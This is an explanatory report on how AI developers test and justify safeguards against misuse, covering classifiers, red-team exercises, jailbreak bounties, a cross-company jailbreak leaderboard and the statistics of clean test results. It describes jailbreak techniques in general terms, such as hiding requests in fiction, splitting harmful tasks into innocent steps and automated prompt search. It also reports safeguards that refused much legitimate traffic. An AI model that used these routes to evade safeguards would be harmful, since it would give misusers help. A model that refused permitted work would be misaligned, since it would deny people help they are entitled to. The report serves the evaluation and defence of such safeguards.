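# How defences against the misuse of AI models are shown to work

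## What the safeguards are and what has to be shown about them

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use safeguards to prevent people from causing serious harm with them. A safeguard is a technical or procedural measure that stops a user from getting harmful help from a model. The companies are mainly concerned about biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. Misuse, in which people with bad intentions try to get help from a model, is only one part of AI safety, which also covers models that do damage unprompted.

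A developer can defend releasing a model by showing that it lacks the ability to help with a weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The inability argument fails once the model has the ability, or once nobody can rule it out. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how three leading developers had already applied stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. In September 2026 OpenAI put a model, Astra, in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity for the first time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful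 cyber tools* (2026). The case for releasing models like these rests on their safeguards, so the developer has to show that the safeguards work.

### The safeguards, in the order a request meets them

Most people use a large model as a hosted service, sending text over the internet to a model that runs on the developer's computers. This lets the developer intervene at several points. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full set of safeguards for a hypothetical developer.

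The first safeguard is an access check, which happens before the user types anything. The developer verifies the customer's identity, much as a bank does, so that someone who loses an account can't simply open another. Access checks can also sort users into tiers. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but keep its most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers.

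The request then goes to an input classifier. A classifier is a model that reads a user's input or another model's output and decides whether to block it. In Clymer and colleagues' arrangement, the input classifier rejects a harmful request at once and logs the incident.

Requests that get past the classifier reach the model itself, where the safeguard is refusal training. The developer trains the model to turn down certain kinds of request, usually by having people or other models rate its answers and adjusting it towards the answers they rate well. Bengio and colleagues note that developers struggle to describe the behaviour they want precisely enough for a model to show it in every situation that will arise.

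If the model answers, an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. The classifier reads the question and the answer together, which helps it catch requests that look innocent but lead to harmful answers.

Monitoring covers more than a single exchange, which matters because a user can divide a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this tactic among the known ways round current safeguards. A developer who reviews the whole account is more likely to notice it. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities.

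The hypothetical developer maintains its other safeguards with two further measures. It pays for reports of successful attacks, and buys them on black markets when the price drops to what an amateur might spend. It also retrains the model and the classifiers on the new attacks every 24 hours.

Real developers describe similar safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, system-wide classifiers, and later detection and disruption of abusers. One of Anthropic's risk reports covers real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bounty programme, threat intelligence and rapid response. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests many of these models, sorts safeguards into three kinds. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the system, system safeguards stop people who do have access from getting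 dangerous behaviour out of it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.

Before any of these measures apply, a developer can remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this kind of measure capability limitation in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

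### When the weights are public

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and alter them. Most of the safeguards above do not come with the download, because the access check, both classifiers, the monitoring and the bans are separate from the model and run on the developer's machines. Well-meaning users may install their own classifier, but malicious users will not.

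Refusal training is part of a model's weights, but a user who has the weights can train it away. Developers have also tried "unlearning", which suppresses hazardous knowledge in a finished model. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data holds up better, because a user can't uncover knowledge that the model never had. In one result reported in the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, filtering resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. A user who has the missing material can still try to teach it to the model.

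Publishing a model's weights also limits the developer's ability to maintain its safeguards. A developer who discovers a hole in a hosted model can close it for everyone the same day, but users of public weights can keep running the old version even after the developer publishes a repaired one.

### A safeguard is one thing, the assurance of it another

A passenger lift has a brake that grips the guide rails if the cabin falls too fast. The brake is the safeguard. The assurance is the evidence that entitles the building's owner to trust the brake, such as the load calculation, the drop test and the inspector's dated signature. Two lifts can have identical brakes and be equally safe, but if only one has this evidence, nobody knows that the other is safe.

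For AI models, assurance means the evidence and argument that justify a stated degree of confidence in a safeguard. It is easy to confuse assurance with the safeguard itself, because developers tend to announce them together. A company that adds another classifier may well have a better safeguard, but it has no better evidence until someone tests the new arrangement. A test that uncovers a serious hole should lower confidence in the safeguard, even though the safeguard is as good as it was before the test.

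The UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers take five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, document the evidence that they suffice, plan regular reassessment, and then decide whether the evidence and plan together are good enough. Only the second step is about the safeguards themselves. The other four are about what has to be shown about them, and the Institute wants outsiders either to gather some of the evidence or to check it.

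The documentation meant to show that safeguards work is less developed than the safeguards themselves. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, begins by noting that the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between models.

### Why an average error rate is not enough

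The lift comparison fails in one respect, because someone who wants to misuse a model looks for weak safeguards on purpose. Lift cables fray through wear, whether or not the brake below is weak, so an engineer can count failures across ten thousand lifts and expect roughly the same next year.

Suppose a classifier blocks 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests in a test collection. This would be a respectable result if its failures were random, but an attacker who finds the request that gets through can send more like it and tell other people. The attacker's success rate may then be close to 100%, even though the classifier still blocks 99.9% of the test collection.

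A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which someone can reuse across most harmful requests in a domain. Studies define "universal" differently. Clymer and colleagues use a strict definition, which requires a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into an input which gets the same answer as unrestricted access would. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition they used.

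The usual measurement is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful help sought, under a stated scoring rule. The rate depends on how answers are scored and how many tries the attacker gets. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. A tester who counts only full marks will report a lower rate than one who counts anything above a half. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers using "prompt injection", inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards, still succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, a success rate of 6.7% per try would produce that result, because 1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5, so the same safeguard could be reported as having a rate of 7% or 50%. Real tries aren't independent, though, because an attacker learns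 from each refusal.

A developer can also get a low attack success rate by making a model refuse everything, but this would make the model useless. The main drawback of a stricter safeguard is over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which presents a benchmark for how well safeguards block misuse while allowing legitimate use, points out that nearly all use of AI in biology is legitimate. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work as cyber misuse. The trade-off between over-refusal and security can improve, however. In *Claude Opus 5*, an account of the documentation for that Anthropic model, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that safety classifiers that had triggered on 42% of a benchmark now triggered on 5%, with little change in measured resistance to attack. The GovAI report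 asks developers to publish false alarms on harmless requests alongside safeguard performance, which seems right, since either number alone is easy to make look good.

### Who the opponent is

How hard a safeguard is to defeat depends on who is trying. The actor discussed most often in this literature is the novice. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Developers use a similar actor in their own thresholds for biological risk. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum finds that they typically ask whether a model would significantly help individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise, compared with the other resources available to them.

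People who already have the expertise need less from the model and can make better use of what they get. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gives limited help to actors who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but said it was uncertain how much the model might speed up actors who could.

The range of possible attackers extends to well-funded groups. Anthropic distinguishes models that can help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from those that can help with novel ones (CB-2). In *Claude Fable 5*, its system card for two models released together, the company placed Mythos 5 in the CB-1 class but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors.

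Evidence that a safeguard stops novices does not show that it stops everyone. A novice who has to spend weeks getting past the classifiers may give up. A well-funded group can pay people to work on getting past them full time, or try to steal the model's weights. If the theft succeeds, the hosted safeguards no longer matter. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, though they thought AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's principles do not cover security against theft.

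### Three claims of rising strength

When a developer says that its safeguards work, it may be claiming any of three things.

The weakest claim is a test claim, which is that the safeguard passed a particular set of tests. It describes past results, and anyone with the records can check it. It covers only the inputs that the testers tried, on the version they tested.

A cost claim goes further and holds that a given actor needs at least a certain amount of time, money or skill to defeat the safeguard. It has to cover methods that no tester thought of, so test records alone can't support it. Clymer and colleagues base theirs on the hours that a red team (people assigned to defeat the safeguard) spends for each harmful request it gets answered, adding hours for the bans it would have received. The figure applies to novices only if the red team is more competent than they are on average and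 has comparable resources and good incentives. The safeguards tested must also be no stronger than those in the released product, and the test requests must resemble a real misuser's.

The strongest claim is a risk claim, which is that the remaining risk is below a threshold. Clymer and colleagues express the threshold as an expected amount of large-scale harm, such as deaths per year or financial damage. To move from a cost claim to a risk claim, a developer has to estimate how many people would attempt harm, how long each would persist, and how likely they would be to succeed with and without the model. The increase in risk from the model being available to these people is called its uplift. Several of these estimates come from surveys of expert judgement, so the claim that matters most for a release decision also relies on the least certain numbers.

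A harmless example shows how much the claims can differ. A school gives its 300 pupils a homework assistant. Teachers also use it for marking, so it has access to the answers for next month's exam, which it must not reveal to pupils. The teachers spend an afternoon asking for the answers in 500 different ways. The assistant refuses every time, so their test claim is true and will stay true.

The following week a pupil spends two hours on the problem, finds a phrasing that works, and posts it in the class chat. The other 299 pupils can then use it in about a minute each, so a cost claim has to measure the easiest route open to an actor, including copying. Whether any harm follows depends on how many pupils are willing to cheat, whether the school notices in time to change the paper, and whether pupils can get the answers elsewhere. No number of refusals by the assistant could have settled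 these questions. If an older pupil had been selling photographs of the exam since September, the assistant added almost nothing to the risk, and the school could defend a risk claim about it even though the safeguard had failed completely.

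## Testing by people and programs that try to defeat the safeguard

The teachers who spent an afternoon asking for next month's exam answers were acting as a red team, but a poor one, because they had nothing to gain from succeeding and stopped when the afternoon ended. The pupil who succeeded a week later wanted the answers. Much of the work in designing a red-team exercise goes into making the testers more like that pupil, and into recording what they did precisely enough for someone else to interpret the result.

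### The steps of an exercise

The organisers first choose the harmful requests that the attackers must get answered. This is difficult because many requests stop looking harmful once the asker leaves out the motive. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the non-profit research group FAR.AI, compared the safeguards of leading models. Two outside experts rated whether each of 180 technical requests could be phrased innocently without changing its substance, and the researchers revised those that could.

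Organisers also have to avoid questions whose answers would be dangerous to give to hundreds of strangers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a set of Anthropic's classifiers with ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and chose questions whose answers were not themselves hazardous. Only four of the attackers' reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than thirty succeeded on the easiest, so a different ten questions could have made the same classifiers look much better or much worse.

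Next, the organisers recruit attackers and decide what to tell them and what to pay them. Organisers often deliberately give attackers advantages that a real misuser lacks, such as knowledge of how the safeguards fit together and feedback after each attempt on which answers counted as successes. They do this because a safeguard that withstands well-informed attackers should also withstand ignorant ones.

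The exercise needs a rule for when to stop. A team that works until its first success measures how long the safeguard lasts, while a team that makes a fixed number of attempts measures how many succeed. Converting one figure into the other requires further assumptions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks.

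A program usually grades the answers, because large exercises produce more text than people can read. Sharma and colleagues built a marking scheme for each question by asking a version of the model without refusal training to answer it and listing the key information in its answers. Another model then checked how much of that information appeared in the answer an attacker had obtained. The attack counted as a success if that answer scored at least half the average score of the answers from the version without refusal training.

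The final step is to publish the results, and those for the model without its safeguards matter as much as those with them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI, recommends that companies report both and observes that most report only one. If an attack on the protected model produces nothing useful, the reader needs to know whether the same attack on the unprotected model would have.

### Fixed prompts, search programs, experts and bounty hunters

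The cheapest test sends a fixed set of prompts to a model and counts the harmful answers. Anyone can repeat it, and every model gets the same prompts, so the results can be used to rank models. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ranks models on a benchmark called FORTRESS, with one score for harmful answers and another for refusing harmless requests. The industry consortium MLCommons has its own benchmark. The main figure in its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* is the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety under ordinary prompts and under jailbreaks.

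Fixed prompts become less useful as tests over time, however, because developers patch attacks that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues therefore adapted published attacks instead of copying them word for word. A more serious problem is that real attackers adjust to the defence they face. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted for the particular defence under test. Researchers have repeatedly designed such attacks against defences that had passed fixed tests, and have broken most of those defences.

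A program can adapt the attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a red team at the UK AI Security Institute asking a model how to make a lethal mixture. When the model declined, the team ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it gave the instructions. Such searches are expensive because each one has to run against a live model, often for a long time, so Timm and colleagues left them out of their comparison. They note, however, that these searches can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

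Human experts bring knowledge of what has worked elsewhere, and staff at the UK AI Security Institute have produced the best-known measurements of how long they need. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests that began in November 2023. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its red-teamers took to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the red team, said that the time for some models went from ten minutes to seven hours over six months.

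These times vary greatly by type of request. Davies reported about five hours for help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributed the difference to companies making their models more robust against a subset of misuse requests. The latest models from different companies took from about thirty minutes to about five hours to break. More capable models were hardly more resistant, since capability scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The team broke every system it tested. In May 2026 The Star reported that the team had recently obtained hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

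Hours of expert time are a better measure of how much effort an attacker needs than a count of blocked prompts, but these hours come from one unusually skilled team. They leave out the years its members spent learning their trade and the tools they had already built, so a novice would presumably need longer. The team has probably also improved with practice, in which case the 40-fold increase understates how much the safeguards improved.

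A bounty pays anyone who succeeds in an attack, so it draws many strangers instead of a few experts, and they try a wider variety of attacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that crowdsourced prompt-injection attacks and recorded more than 60,000 successes. But a bounty only collects attacks from people who take part on its terms, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who discover jailbreaks currently have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies.

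### The Constitutional Classifiers study

Anthropic tested successive versions of one defence with a bounty, a set of automated attacks and a public trial, and got quite different results.

The defence takes its name from a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the classifiers should allow and block. The list for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with buying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a model without refusal training write requests in each category and answers to them. They produced more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they had a model invent further attacks from descriptions of existing ones. They also added a large pool of harmless text so that the classifiers would learn what not to block. They trained two language models on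 this data, one to check the user's input and one to check the answer.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing. A model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and a classifier that waited for the end would let the user read everything first. So after each token the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. During training, the quantity to minimise was

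loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + (error in the harm estimate, summed over every position in the answer).

The second term trains the classifier to recognise a harmful answer as early as possible. The other term preserves the classifier's general language ability, and λ sets that term's weight. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced the current estimate with the highest estimate so far, because in real use a stopped answer stays stopped even if the next few words would have been harmless.

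A prototype was tested in a two-month bounty programme run through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. There were 800 applications, and 405 people were invited. Of these, 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants learned how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could resubmit once after hearing which of their answers had passed. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the ten questions the participant had got the model to answer. The programme paid out $95,000 in total.

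Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours worked from usage logs, which they calibrated against participants' survey answers. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in most descriptions of the study is therefore a cautious figure from the low end of the range, although the researchers also warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

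None of the 113 reports showed the protected model answering all ten questions, even at half the detail of the unprotected model. Nine showed it answering more than six at that level. When the graders required the same detail as the unprotected model, no report showed more than five answers, and the most successful participant got six across all their reports.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the deployment rather than the classifier, which is fair in a study of classifiers, though someone trying to misuse the model could exploit either kind of flaw.

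The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected to the target itself, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues set the target high because, they argue, a novice needs reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. Their best attacker got full answers to 60% of the questions. If a process had ten steps, each needing a full answer, and the chances were independent, such an attacker would get through all ten about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). Sharma and colleagues present their own, slightly more elaborate version of this calculation as an illustration only. The calculation applies to a novice who depends on the model throughout. It applies much less well to someone who needs help with only three of the ten steps, and for that person Willison's objection seems right.

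Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the bounty's queries with different parts of the defence switched on:

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | about 16% |
| Refusal training only | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The top row is low because the attackers had disguised their requests so heavily that even a model that didn't refuse seldom gave an answer that scored. The row shows that most of the 99.5% of attacks that failed against the safeguards would have failed anyway. The safeguards stopped about 97% of the attacks that would have worked, which is still impressive.

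The prototype achieved this but refused too much to be released. It would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons. They expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and trained the classifiers from a smaller model. The new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7%. On automatically generated jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4% with the classifiers.

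The prototype that withstood 3,000 hours of attack refused 44% of traffic. The 0.38% figure for lost usefulness comes from the later version, which faced only automated attacks in that study. The two results together therefore don't show that a classifier can withstand 3,000 hours of attack with almost no loss of usefulness.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

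If the trial had run only from Monday to Friday, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had defeated the system. The company points out that the trial was easier than real misuse in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real misuser would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. Both points are reasonable, but they concern how hard the jailbreak was to find. Once someone has found and shared a universal jailbreak, other people can use it without the grader.

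The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI attacked various versions of the successor system, as did red-teamers recruited with HackerOne's help (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). A classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more, and some of the classifiers read the model's internal activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that in over 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an undefended model would give. The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic and uses a fortieth of the compute of the researchers' baseline design. The refusal rate has evidently fallen a long way since the 44% prototype. The evidence on robustness is harder to compare, since 1,700 hours is less than half the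 effort that went into the public trial.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

A developer that tests its own safeguards usually compares them with its previous ones, so outsiders learn little about how they compare with a competitor's. In July 2026 FAR.AI published a leaderboard of flagship models from four companies, all tested with the same set of attacks.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of them can each carry a harmful request alone, for instance by embedding it in a fictional document. The others strengthen or disguise the request, or follow it up after the model has answered. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

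The team then narrowed these attacks down in stages to save money. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it worked on at least half of the eight in some field, they tried it on 24 new requests in that field, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the field's full set of 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

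| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The totals are 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's hand-made attacks were universal in at least one field, compared with 6.3% of the program's random ones. But the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the program. Across the two weak models and five fields, the two methods' success rates followed almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical order). A cheap random search may therefore be a good way for a developer to find where its safeguards are weak, even if it greatly underestimates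 how often a skilled attacker would get through.

The $58 figure for Grok is the amount FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The "over $14,200" figure is a statistical lower bound, because FAR.AI found none in that case. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an economical attacker would spend to find a single jailbreak and confirm that it works, correcting for attacks that are nearly identical. Excluding biology, that estimate is between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the field, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. FAR.AI's own announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok in the cyber field, where the more careful method gives $206. The order of the models is the same under every setting the team tried. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

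Meeting FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards "does not guarantee a secure model", Timm and colleagues write, but failing it shows that a model lacks defences that other companies have already publicly described and deployed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A failure is therefore stronger evidence than a pass. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted a sample of known techniques, none of which adapted to the model's replies. By the end of 2025, Davies's team, which does adapt its attacks, had broken every system it had tested.

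### How grading, instructions and single prompts change the result

Paid attackers aim at whatever earns the payment, which in the Constitutional Classifiers bounty was a high score from the grader. In the best reports, participants raised their scores mainly by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless and collecting marks for general knowledge, or by getting the model to write at such length that some of the expected information appeared. Sharma and colleagues concluded that grading was the weakest part of their system, and that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to a misuser than their scores suggested. The payment also gave participants no reason to seek more than half the detail the unprotected model would give, so stronger attacks may have gone undiscovered.

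Graders make mistakes in the other direction too. In the public trial, Anthropic used its model Claude as the grader. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run.

Timm and colleagues checked their automatic grader against 600 answers labelled by people, and it agreed with them 89% of the time. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes, and a third of those in biology. These misses could matter a good deal when an attack must score at least 75% to count as universal. If the grader misses a third of successes whatever the attack, an attack that works on every biology request will score about 67% and won't count as universal.

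Random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models, not even Grok or Gemini, possibly in part because the grader missed some successful jailbreaks. The misses may be mostly borderline answers, which would make their effect smaller. They probably don't explain the clean scores of the two strongest models, because people who read 100 answers from each of two earlier models by the same companies confirmed no successful jailbreaks.

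Even within one study, the definition of success can vary. In the bounty, Sharma and colleagues required half the unprotected model's score, but in the automated test an answer could count if it covered a quarter of the expected topics, including at least two harmful ones. The 4.4% from the automated test and the 0.5% from the rerun of the bounty's queries therefore don't measure the same thing.

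The wording of the testers' instructions also affects how many attacks succeed. Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including ones run by Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. They had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. They then gave each version to the same attacking model, which used the same method to produce 100 attacks for each of five open-weight models, or 22,500 in total.

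Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad kind of harm or one particular harm than when they were moderately specific. Short and long instructions also had higher success rates than medium-length ones. Success rates were higher when instructions included examples of harm and lower when they included definitions of it, even though a careful organiser would naturally want to include definitions. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they used a leading model as both attacker and target.

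The attackers in this experiment were all models, so human testers might respond differently. The experiment also did not control length, examples and definitions separately across the five original texts, which makes it difficult to distinguish their effects. Still, the success rate changed even though the attacker and the method stayed the same. Two companies with equally strong safeguards may therefore report different attack success rates because their instruction sheets differ. Feffer and colleagues ask organisers to publish the instructions along with the results, and almost the only obstacle is the worry that some instructions would help real attackers.

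In a November 2026 research paper, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests scored by refusal rate may not show how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard. A model may refuse a request and then grant it after several follow-up questions. In one of the paper's examples, a user presents a romance scam bit by bit as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and each question looks harmless by itself. A model can also get a high refusal rate by refusing people who need help, such as someone who mentions suicidal thoughts.

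Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and reply to each of the tested model's answers, and failing the tested model if any answer is inappropriate. It also warns that models used as judges may give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own company, and may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning.

Longer conversations give an attacker more chances, so a model with the same safeguards will usually score worse on this kind of test than on single prompts. FAR.AI's leaderboard falls between the two. Some of its attacks included a follow-up message, but the team wrote these messages in advance and sent them regardless of the model's answers, which a patient misuser would have no reason to do.

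## What a clean test result proves

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among its 1,000 random attacks. Developers often report similar clean results, meaning tests in which nobody observed a harmful output. From a clean result, anyone can calculate an upper limit on how often the safeguard fails on inputs from the same source as those in the test, but the result can't show that the safeguard never fails.

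### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard fails on a share p of a large collection of prompts, and a tester draws n of them at random. Each prompt has a 1 − p chance of producing nothing harmful, so if the draws are independent, the chance that all n produce nothing harmful is (1 − p)ⁿ. A safeguard that fails on 1% of prompts would therefore produce a clean result in about 37% of 100-prompt tests (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

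To set an upper limit, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would be rarer still, so the tester can reject those higher rates with 95% confidence. When n is large, the formula comes very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors, who face the same problem when a small trial shows no side effects, in a 1983 article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

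*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact formula to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all 520, its failure rate on requests of that kind is at most 0.57%, with 95% confidence. A service that received a million such requests could still answer about 5,700 of them.

The 95% is not the chance that the true rate is below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on how likely a high rate seemed before the test.

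### Attacks outside the pool

The same formula works for any event that a tester counts, including universal jailbreaks. With none in 1,000 random attacks, it gives 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. So at most about 0.3% of attacks drawn in the same way would be universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol of a kind that FAR.AI's grading can detect.

Even that low rate could mean many universal jailbreaks, because Timm and colleagues count at least 100 million combinations. If each were equally likely to come up, 0.3% of them would be at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The test can't rule out that many, though there may be none.

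The upper limit on the success rate also depends on who chooses the attacks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI's red-teamer succeeded about 25 times as often as random search. The red-teamer's 500 attacks all failed against the two strongest models, which would give a limit of 0.6% under the rule of three. But one person chose those attacks by hand, so they aren't a random sample, and the limit would apply to little beyond the kinds of attack that person tends to choose.

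The pool contained no attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so the test puts no limit on how often such attacks succeed. Similarly, after 500 refusals, the teachers who tested the homework assistant could have claimed that at most 0.6% of the phrasings a teacher would think of get the answers, but nothing about the phrasings a pupil would think of.

Kaur makes the general point mathematically. Suppose testers draw prompts from one distribution and real users draw from another. All of the model's failures might lie in a region that testers almost never reach and users almost always do. The test would then come back clean even though the model fails on nearly every real request. To apply a limit from the test to real use, a developer needs some reason to think that the two distributions are alike. A certificate, the kind of mathematical guarantee covered in a later section, covers a defined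 set of inputs without sampling, but it doesn't apply outside that set.

Benchmark prompts seem to differ from real queries. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another popular set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a standard measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A second measure, based on meaning, gave almost the same result. However, the real queries came from ordinary users, and a test of safeguards isn't meant to resemble ordinary use. The benchmarks should instead be compared with prompts from people attempting serious harm, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

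### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper limit doesn't tell a developer whether to release a model. In the same paper, a preprint from July 2026 with a single author, Kaur works out how much a clean result should shift the odds between two hypotheses. One is that the model is unsafe and fails at a rate p_u. The other is that it is acceptably safe and fails at a lower rate p_s, which Kaur mostly sets at half of p_u. An unsafe model passes all n prompts with probability (1 − p_u)ⁿ and a safe one with probability (1 − p_s)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

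[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the updated odds after a clean result. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

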